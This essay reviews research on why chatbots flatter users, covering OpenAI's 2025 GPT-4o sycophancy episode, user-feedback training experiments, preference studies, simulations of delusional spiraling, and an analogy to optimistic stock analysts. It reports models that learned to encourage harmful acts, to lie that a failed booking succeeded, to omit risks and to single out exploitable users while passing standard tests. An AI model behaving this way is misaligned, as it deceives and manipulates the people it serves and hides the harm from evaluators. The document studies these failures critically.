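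The 0.1 percent figure probably understates demand, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima's Journal article. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". A victims' support group thought the retirement was overdue, because most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o.

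### Who complained, and about what

Public criticism seemed to work quickly in April, since OpenAI gave up on HH two days after finishing the release. But the complaints came from vocal users on sites such as X and Reddit, while the A/B testers had liked HH. One likely reason is that each tester saw only ChatGPT's praise for her own ideas, while people who read other users' screenshots could see that it praised nearly everything, including soggy cereal. Most advice is private, so its recipients can't make that comparison.

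Users also seem to have reacted more to the sudden change in flattery than to its level. GG had been out for about a month without a comparable backlash, and it became the default again after the rollback. ChatGPT kept validating some users' delusions through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI hadn't noticed the scale of the problem because it wasn't yet checking conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, although it was checking them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. These cases don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and OpenAI has said that question remains open.

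A person who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret is unlikely to complain about flattery. She may use it for hours every day, which a company that tracks daily use would count as success. OpenAI had some evidence of this problem from a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The result suggests that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit, though it doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, because troubled people may use chatbots more.

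Engagement metrics can also miss users who have lost trust in the advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many users blamed sycophancy on a deliberate decision to maximise engagement. Some had stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. A user who only asks it to draft an email every morning still counts as a daily active user.

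### What happens when researchers train on approval

Unlike OpenAI's April update, experiments can change one part of training at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with real users of its AI chatbot. They trained a model to predict which responses users would give a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart, and used its predictions as a reward signal. They then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

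In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version that gave them no weight, and the third received 28 percent more. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28 percent increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. In separate scoring by Meta's reward models, helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety fell by a similar amount in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts could also produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often used hearts to end a conversation.

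This study also shows why a company might choose such a signal. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day feedback had a 10 percentage point higher share of hearts had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. The experiment is still the closest published parallel to OpenAI's added signal, though it shows a change in tone more clearly than a change in advice.

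*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the updated version.

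They tested four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it then had a good experience in the simulation. The model learned to leave out the risks.
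- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In the first situation, the result held even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An A/B test that compared average ratings would probably miss this. The standard sycophancy tests that Williams and colleagues tried also missed it, and the trained models often scored about the same on them as before.

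The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some situations. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

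Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that the third situation isn't realistic. Their experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do, but it can't show how often real people give such feedback.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at competition more directly. They had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the message the majority preferred. In the more successful of two methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. The table gives the results of the more successful method. The gain is the trained model's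 win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

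The paper's headline finding is that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 percent while engagement rose by 7.5 percent. The 188.6 percent increase was from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. The full results still support the weaker claim that training for an audience's approval usually increased false or harmful content, by a few percentage points at most.

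El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive. But a sales pitch serves the seller, so the bias in that task resembles a payer conflict. A chatbot that flatters its own subscriber is closer to the situations Williams and colleagues studied.

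Both experiments depend on simulated audiences, which may behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. When one side of a real conversation became more sycophantic, the other tended to do the same, but in simulated conversations the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation could therefore exaggerate how readily people reward flattery, or miss how flattery builds up over a long conversation.

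### How much of the problem comes from users' preferences

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a company trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism in an idealised form of training, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In that setting,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(reward gap / *β*)

where the reward gap is how much higher an agreeing answer scores, and *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In an invented example, a model agrees with a mistaken user 20 percent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons. Under the usual method of turning such choices into scores, the reward gap is about 0.2. If *β* is 1, training raises agreement to only 23 percent. If *β* is 0.1, it raises it to 65 percent, although the raters were almost evenly split.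 Real training is less exact, but the example shows why a small bias in feedback isn't necessarily harmless.

The size of the bias depends on whose preferences a company collects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three sets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference for agreeable answers came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

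Chatbot Arena's results were more worrying for advice. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage. In the third set, Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study diverse values, agreeable answers had a 2.3-point disadvantage on such claims. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Altman's goal of topping LM Arena would therefore give OpenAI a reason to make its models more agreeable, unless the site's visitors have changed.

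Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personalisation can also increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer result suggests that the personalisation Altman asked for in December could increase agreement even if OpenAI gave user feedback no extra weight.

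Some sycophancy appears before a company trains a model on anyone's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and validated users who asked for personal advice. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, every model already had at least 92 percent of its final sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

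The largest late increase followed training that rewarded answers whose correctness can be verified. OLMo 3 agreed with the user's opinion in 79.6 percent of cases before preference training, 81.8 percent after it, and 93.5 percent after this further stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in all their training data, including the example answers they choose themselves.

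These were small open models, not commercial chatbots trained on the clicks of hundreds of millions of users, so the finding doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of HH. It may help explain why GG still flattered users after OpenAI had removed the April changes. Removing a reward signal can undo what that signal added, but not what the model learned from earlier examples and side-by-side comparisons.

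## Do users choose flattering chatbots?

In experiments, people usually prefer a chatbot that affirms them to one that stays neutral or opposes them, but there is little sign that they want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give. Companies could keep winning customers by adding flattery if users always preferred more, but if users like roughly the current amount, a company gains nothing by adding more and may lose customers by cutting back.

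### Approval or disapproval

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. It includes three experiments on a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster in each dispute to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either agreed with that verdict or told them they had done nothing wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

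In these live chats, people who got the sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher (about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale) than people who got the other version. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. They were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right in the conflict they discussed, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. These were real conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some who were unwilling to apologise may have been right.

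Cheng and colleagues report that the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No company is likely to sell such a product. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

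The sycophantic version was closer to what people actually use, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Tests of 11 models found that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure that only makes sense as a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the asker's actions in 39 percent of cases and the models in about 87 percent, a gap of 48 points. On Reddit posts that the forum had condemned, the models averaged 51 percent and the human rate was zero by design, which rules out a ratio. Stanford (2026) attributes the 49 percent to these two sets of questions together, and their gaps average about 49 points.

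If read as a ratio, the number understates the difference on general questions, where the models endorsed the asker more than twice as often as people did. But the 87 percent covers only answers that clearly took a side. The median model did so on only about 885 of 3,027 general questions, so it explicitly endorsed the asker on roughly a quarter of them.

### Approval or neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and then discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Each person then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected from random choice. It was the most popular choice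 whichever chatbot people had tried first.

People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Many who chose the flattering chatbot therefore seem to have wanted something other than advice, and weren't simply mistaking flattery for good advice.

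The neutral chatbot differed from an ordinary one. Models lean towards agreement by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove any validating or affirming language from each reply. Replies without such language may seem cold even with identical instructions on tone, so some of the 54.6 percent may have been choosing warmth.

The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. They assigned some participants to have 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots, and others to use no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people assigned the neutral chatbot, those assigned the sycophantic one found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference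 was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem with someone close to them. The effect was small, but it matters for whether competition can correct bad advice, because friends compete with chatbots as advisors. A friend is probably the advisor most likely to tell a woman that her café will run out of money. If flattery makes her less likely to ask that friend, she may not find out that the chatbot was wrong.

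### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people want a chatbot that is more sycophantic than an ordinary one. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill and naming a price for two bags of coffee. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

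With the instruction, 77 percent of the considerations that the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62 percent in the ordinary version. But people rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether participants wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and honoured the choice for a randomly selected 1 percent of them. About 65 percent wanted the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. This difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to make a sizeable increase in demand from sycophancy unlikely. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised demand by more than 5 percentage points.

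In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested both less and more sycophancy than usual. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

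People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also trusted it less and found it less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. Ratings for the sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from those for the ordinary version. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery, but not one as large as the drop in ratings for the accuracy-first version.

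The gap in the title is between these ratings and the results of a separate test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. The people in the experiment were discussing opinions, so none of them preferred a wrong answer to a right one. They may have disliked being made to doubt their opinions, since their confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 4 percent of those with the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions could have changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it agreed, so the lower ratings may partly reflect how it disagreed.

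### Why the results conflict

Most of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemned the user's actions | Affirmed them about as often as commercial models do | People were more willing to return to the flattering version |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Agreed with and supported the user | 54.6% chose the flattering version |
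| Naveed and Fain | Put accuracy before agreement | Ordinary chatbot | People were more satisfied with the ordinary chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary chatbot | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Told to build the user's confidence | People slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot |

People seem to like chatbots more as they become more agreeable, but only up to about the level of ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, a company has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic and a good reason not to make it much less so. The main evidence against this is OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025, in which users preferred the more sycophantic version, though that version also differed in other ways.

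The studies also covered different subjects. Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues studied personal problems, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were typical of economics labs. People may want more support when deciding whether to leave a husband than when estimating a tax bill. Personal stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain's participants disliked the less agreeable chatbot even when the subject was plastic bags. Nobody has compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one on personal dilemmas, where extra flattery would be most likely to attract users.

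People's choice of chatbot probably also depends on what they want from the conversation. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants according to how well they did. In tasks with a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention it, so flattery got in the way of something participants wanted. But someone describing a quarrel with her sister may mainly want to feel understood, and flattery helps with that.

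Users may not know that they prefer flattering chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from an advisor, they valued care and recognition much more from friends and family than from AI. But a different group rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one on those kinds of support, and no higher on practical advice. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. A company that relied on such surveys might overestimate how highly users would rate an honest chatbot.

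The three-week study found no sign that flattery pleases people at first but annoys them later. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Their other ratings stayed flat or slipped slightly, but remained above those of the neutral group. However, these participants had no other chatbot to compare it with, and many people have been using ChatGPT for much longer than three weeks.

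Flattery annoys some long-term users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users detected flattery by asking Claude or Gemini the same question, and one did so by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. Others wrote standing instructions to stop the flattery. But people dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes sought affirmation. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, so the study can't show how common either reaction is. It does suggest that users differ in ways an average preference doesn't show, as does the finding that 45 percent of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants turned down the sycophantic chatbot.

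### Are chatbots becoming more sycophantic?

If competition kept rewarding more flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the opening messages from their experiment, two for each of the 30 tasks, to 102 other models from 17 companies. They measured what share of the considerations in each model's first replies supported the user's leaning.

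Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 there has been no clear trend (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero). About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version that participants liked slightly less.

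This is good evidence against a continuing race towards flattery, at least in answers to questions like these. It is weaker evidence that the market doesn't reward flattery at all, because the trend would also be flat if companies had already found the level users like best and competition kept them there. The result fits that explanation as well as the view that sycophancy comes from training methods and has little to do with customers.

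The comparison also leaves out much of what makes a chatbot agreeable in practice. The researchers mostly reached the models through developer interfaces, with the experiment's own instructions and no memory of the user. They measured only the first reply, so a model that gave in after the user objected would have scored no worse than one that kept its answer. They also counted each model equally, regardless of how many people used it.

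### Can users see through flattery?

Flattery would matter less if users expected it and made allowances. Conlon and Schwardmann think that many do, because the ordinary chatbot in their experiment brought people with opposing leanings closer together, even though it mostly told each side what it wanted to hear. Without a chatbot, the two sides' final choices were about one standard deviation apart. Among people who talked to the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push the two sides further apart. The chatbot also reduced people's errors in tasks with a right answer.

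Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users know roughly how much a chatbot slants its answers and subtract the slant. In an invented example, two business partners separately ask a chatbot how many customers their café will get each day. One expects 100 and the other expects 20, while the chatbot's evidence points to 60. It shifts its answer by 15 towards whoever is asking, so it tells the optimist 75 and the pessimist 45. If both partners know the size of the shift, both work back to 60. If each then settles halfway between 60 and her own guess, they end up at 80 and 40, and the gap between them shrinks from 80 customers to 40.

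Suppose the company doubles the shading to 30 without telling anyone. The optimist hears 90 and still subtracts only 15, so she takes the evidence to be 75. The pessimist hears 30, adds 15, and takes the evidence to be 45. They end up at 87.5 and 32.5, a gap of 55. The unexpected flattery has made the advice less informative, but the partners are still closer than when they started. Similarly, in the experiment, the two sides moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer with the more sycophantic chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no movement, but they didn't move apart.

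Users who discount advice for flattery would find an honest company's chatbot gloomier than it was until they learned that it didn't flatter. If it told the optimist 60, she would subtract the usual 15 and conclude that the evidence pointed to 45. This discounting can therefore give companies a reason to keep flattering users, even though nobody is fooled.

The evidence that users discount a chatbot's slant is weaker than the evidence that the gap narrowed. If the two partners had taken the original 75 and 45 at face value, they would also have ended up 55 apart, closer than they began. Even a user who suspects nothing can learn from a slanted advisor, and 38 percent of the points that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. So the narrowing shows that the chatbot passed on information, but it doesn't show that users corrected for its slant. People who used AI at least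 weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which is better evidence of discounting, since this should happen if experience teaches them to expect flattery. But regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may simply have paid more attention.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people don't discount flattering advice much. In one experiment, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but its flattery changed their judgement just as much. This is only indirect evidence, because telling people that a reply came from an AI doesn't warn them that it may be flattering. More worryingly, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", about as often as others described the critical one that way. This suggests that many didn't notice the slant,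 which would make it hard for them to correct for it.

Even users who know about the slant may not be able to remove it. The partners in the example could subtract 15 because the shading was a fixed number. Users in Cheng and Reshidi's model can't tell how much to correct because they don't know whether the AI is weak or strong. Slant by omission is even harder to undo.

### How a rational user can be misled

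*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on users' good sense. The simulated user in the paper updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, so her mistakes can't come from foolishness or wishful thinking.

The user wants to know whether something is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts with even odds. In each round she states an opinion, and is more likely to state the one she finds more probable. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she stated, and makes something up if necessary. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

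The danger is a feedback loop in which early misleading evidence makes the user more likely to state a false opinion, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false opinion. When the user believed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened if it really was impartial, but it happened in half of the conversations if every reply was sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten misled her significantly more often than an impartial one.

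Forbidding the chatbot to lie helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to mention. In each round of the simulation, the chatbot has two pieces of evidence. If the user states the false opinion, each piece has a 40 percent chance of supporting it, so a chatbot that never lies can still confirm the user's mistake in 64 percent of rounds.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its replies, but had to work out from its behaviour how often it was being sycophantic. She believed falsehoods less often, but a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead her, even if it said only true things.

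This weakens the discounting argument less than it seems to. Suppose a user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and knows exactly how a chatbot chooses what to say, including how often it flatters. If the claim is false and she reasons by the rules of probability, her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of it is at most about 1 in 99, whatever the chatbot's method. The warned user was in a worse position because she had to guess how sycophantic her chatbot was. Both arguments depend on how well people know their chatbot's slant, and that knowledge goes out of date whenever a company changes its model.

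Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment couldn't have detected such spirals because its chatbots sent only four or five messages per conversation. In the simulation, a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood only after receiving at least 12 more reports for it than against it. Average results can also miss rare harms, since sycophantic advice could bring most people's decisions slightly closer together and still lead a few people into delusion over hundreds of messages.

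Real cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy may not be enough to protect people. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on anyway. Such users may also be among the most active. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible causes of these delusions, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, since people deep in a delusion may both talk more and receive more endorsements.

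### Subscriptions and switching

None of these experiments measured whether anyone paid for a chatbot, cancelled a subscription or switched to a competitor. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return. Conlon and Schwardmann's question about a later task had real consequences for only 1 percent of participants, who stood to gain or lose just a few minutes with a chatbot they liked. In the three-week study, 84 percent of people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between groups. But the researchers paid participants to come back, so the similar dropout rates don't show whether flattery affects how often people return by choice.

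The chatbots in the experiments also had no brand, price or memory of past conversations. A real customer might tolerate flattery because the chatbot is good at spreadsheets, or blunt advice because it has details of her business from earlier conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants cared more than three times as much about getting the newer model as about avoiding extra flattery. If paying customers are similar, a company with a clearly better model could risk making it less agreeable, while one with an average model might not take that risk.

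A company could measure this directly by running a year-long A/B test of a less sycophantic version and counting how many subscribers cancelled. The new version would have to be just as warm and differ only in how readily it agreed with users, or the results would be hard to interpret for the same reason as Naveed and Fain's ratings. The company would also need to follow up on some of the decisions people made with the chatbot's help, because cancellations alone wouldn't show whether the advice was good.

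## Stock analysts and the rewards for optimism

Researchers can check stock analysts' advice in a way that nobody has yet checked a chatbot's. Companies publish their profits, so researchers can see whether each profit forecast was too high or too low, and databases record who made it and where that person worked next. These records show that employers rewarded optimism as well as accuracy, and that forecasts for a company became more optimistic when it lost one of the analysts who followed it.

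### How banks paid for research

Investors rarely paid for sell-side research directly. *Broker Trading Volume* (Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar, 2019) explains that American firms have historically funded it mainly from investment banking fees and trading commissions. Until the 2003 settlement on analyst research restricted the use of banking fees, both sources gave analysts a reason to be optimistic.

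The largest fees came from companies selling shares. A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), hires a bank as its underwriter to set the price and find buyers. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys in which about three quarters of executives at such companies called the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in their choice. The executives also expected the analyst to cover the company afterwards, presumably in favourable terms. Analysts who helped win these deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. In 1992, the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that stated a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

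Commissions favoured optimism because good news tends to produce more trades. Any investor can act on a recommendation to buy, but a recommendation to sell mostly interests people who already own the stock. Others could profit from it only by short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less), which is often costly or restricted.

Analysts also needed company managers to talk to them. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) describes managers who telephoned to complain about low ratings and "froze out" analysts who wouldn't recommend their stock. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts biased their profit forecasts to get better access to managers' private information, whether or not their employer had an investment bank. Leaving a bank for an independent research firm therefore wouldn't free an analyst from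 this pressure.

Banking fees create a payer conflict, and the need for access to managers creates something close to one, because the companies that analysts cover control both the fees and the information. Commissions are different because investors pay them, and the brokerage gains from optimism whether or not its clients want to hear it. Some pressure also came from readers. Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that investors who already owned a stock might push analysts to keep recommending it. This audience demand would have remained even if no bank had wanted a company's business.

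### Analysts whose own bank sold the shares

Michaely and Womack tested whether an underwriter's analyst gives better advice than outsiders or recommends the stock to please the client. The analyst might know more because an underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares. The researchers followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 recommendations to buy their shares within a year, 112 from analysts at the lead underwriter and 102 from analysts at other firms.

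The table shows how the recommended stocks performed on average, compared with stocks of companies of similar size.

| Period | Recommended by lead underwriter | Recommended by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend stocks whose prices had been slipping, when a client would most have wanted help. Investors seem to have been somewhat sceptical, since prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance. But they weren't sceptical enough, because after a year the underwriters' picks trailed other analysts' picks by 18.4 percentage points, or by 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation.

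Differences in skill between banks don't explain the gap. Of the 14 largest underwriters, 12 did better when they recommended companies that other banks had taken public than when they recommended their own.

A dissenting paper, *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that conflicted research helped the capital markets because a bank could use favourable research to signal good inside information that securities law made too costly to communicate in other ways. But if that had been the main effect in 1990 and 1991, the underwriters' picks should have done at least as well as the outsiders'.

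A more innocent explanation is that a company is likely to hire the bank that values it most highly, and that bank's analyst may sincerely think too well of it. This could happen at all 14 banks, so the comparison within each bank doesn't rule it out. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals which explanation they found more convincing, and 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are telling because they were judging their own industry, but the survey measured opinion, and its cover letter had already described the pattern as a bias.

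An investor who relies on an overly optimistic recommendation loses the same amount whether the analyst was influenced by banking fees or sincerely believed in the company, but separating analysts' pay from those fees would not correct sincere optimism.

Comparing underwriters with other firms may also understate the pressure from banking. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that a bank may want business from companies that aren't yet its clients. Some of the "independent" analysts in such comparisons may therefore have had a conflict too.

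### What happened to optimistic analysts' careers

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) looked for rewards in analysts' careers. They didn't know what analysts earned, so they tracked moves between employers for about 12,000 analysts at 600 firms from 1983 to 2000. They counted a firm as prestigious if it was among the ten with the most winning analysts in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of money managers. These firms paid much more, so a move to one was usually a promotion.

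Analysts' careers benefited from both accuracy and optimism. Analysts who were extremely inaccurate compared with others covering the same stocks were about 62 percent more likely to move down from a prestigious firm, and extremely accurate ones were about 52 percent more likely to move up to one. Among analysts of similar accuracy, those who most often forecast higher profits than their peers were 38 percent less likely to move down and 90 percent more likely to move up.

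In a typical year, only about 2.7 percent of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up, so the 90 percent figure means that strong optimism raised the chance by about 2.5 percentage points. That is still a large advantage over a career.

Accuracy seemed to matter less and optimism more for analysts covering stocks their own employer had underwritten. The same was true during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. These differences are less certain than the main result, and the larger reward for optimism during the boom could be due to chance.

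Hong and Kubik couldn't tell why employers promoted optimists. Perhaps optimistic analysts were also better salespeople. Lehmer and colleagues give a more specific answer, using data on 18 large brokerages from 2011 to 2015, after the reforms had weakened the link with banking fees. They measured each brokerage's share of the trading in a stock around the time its analyst published a forecast. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism increased that share by 1.1 percent of its average, and the same move in accuracy was associated with a 1.3 percent increase. Analysts who generated less trading were more likely to end up at a smaller or less prestigious firm.

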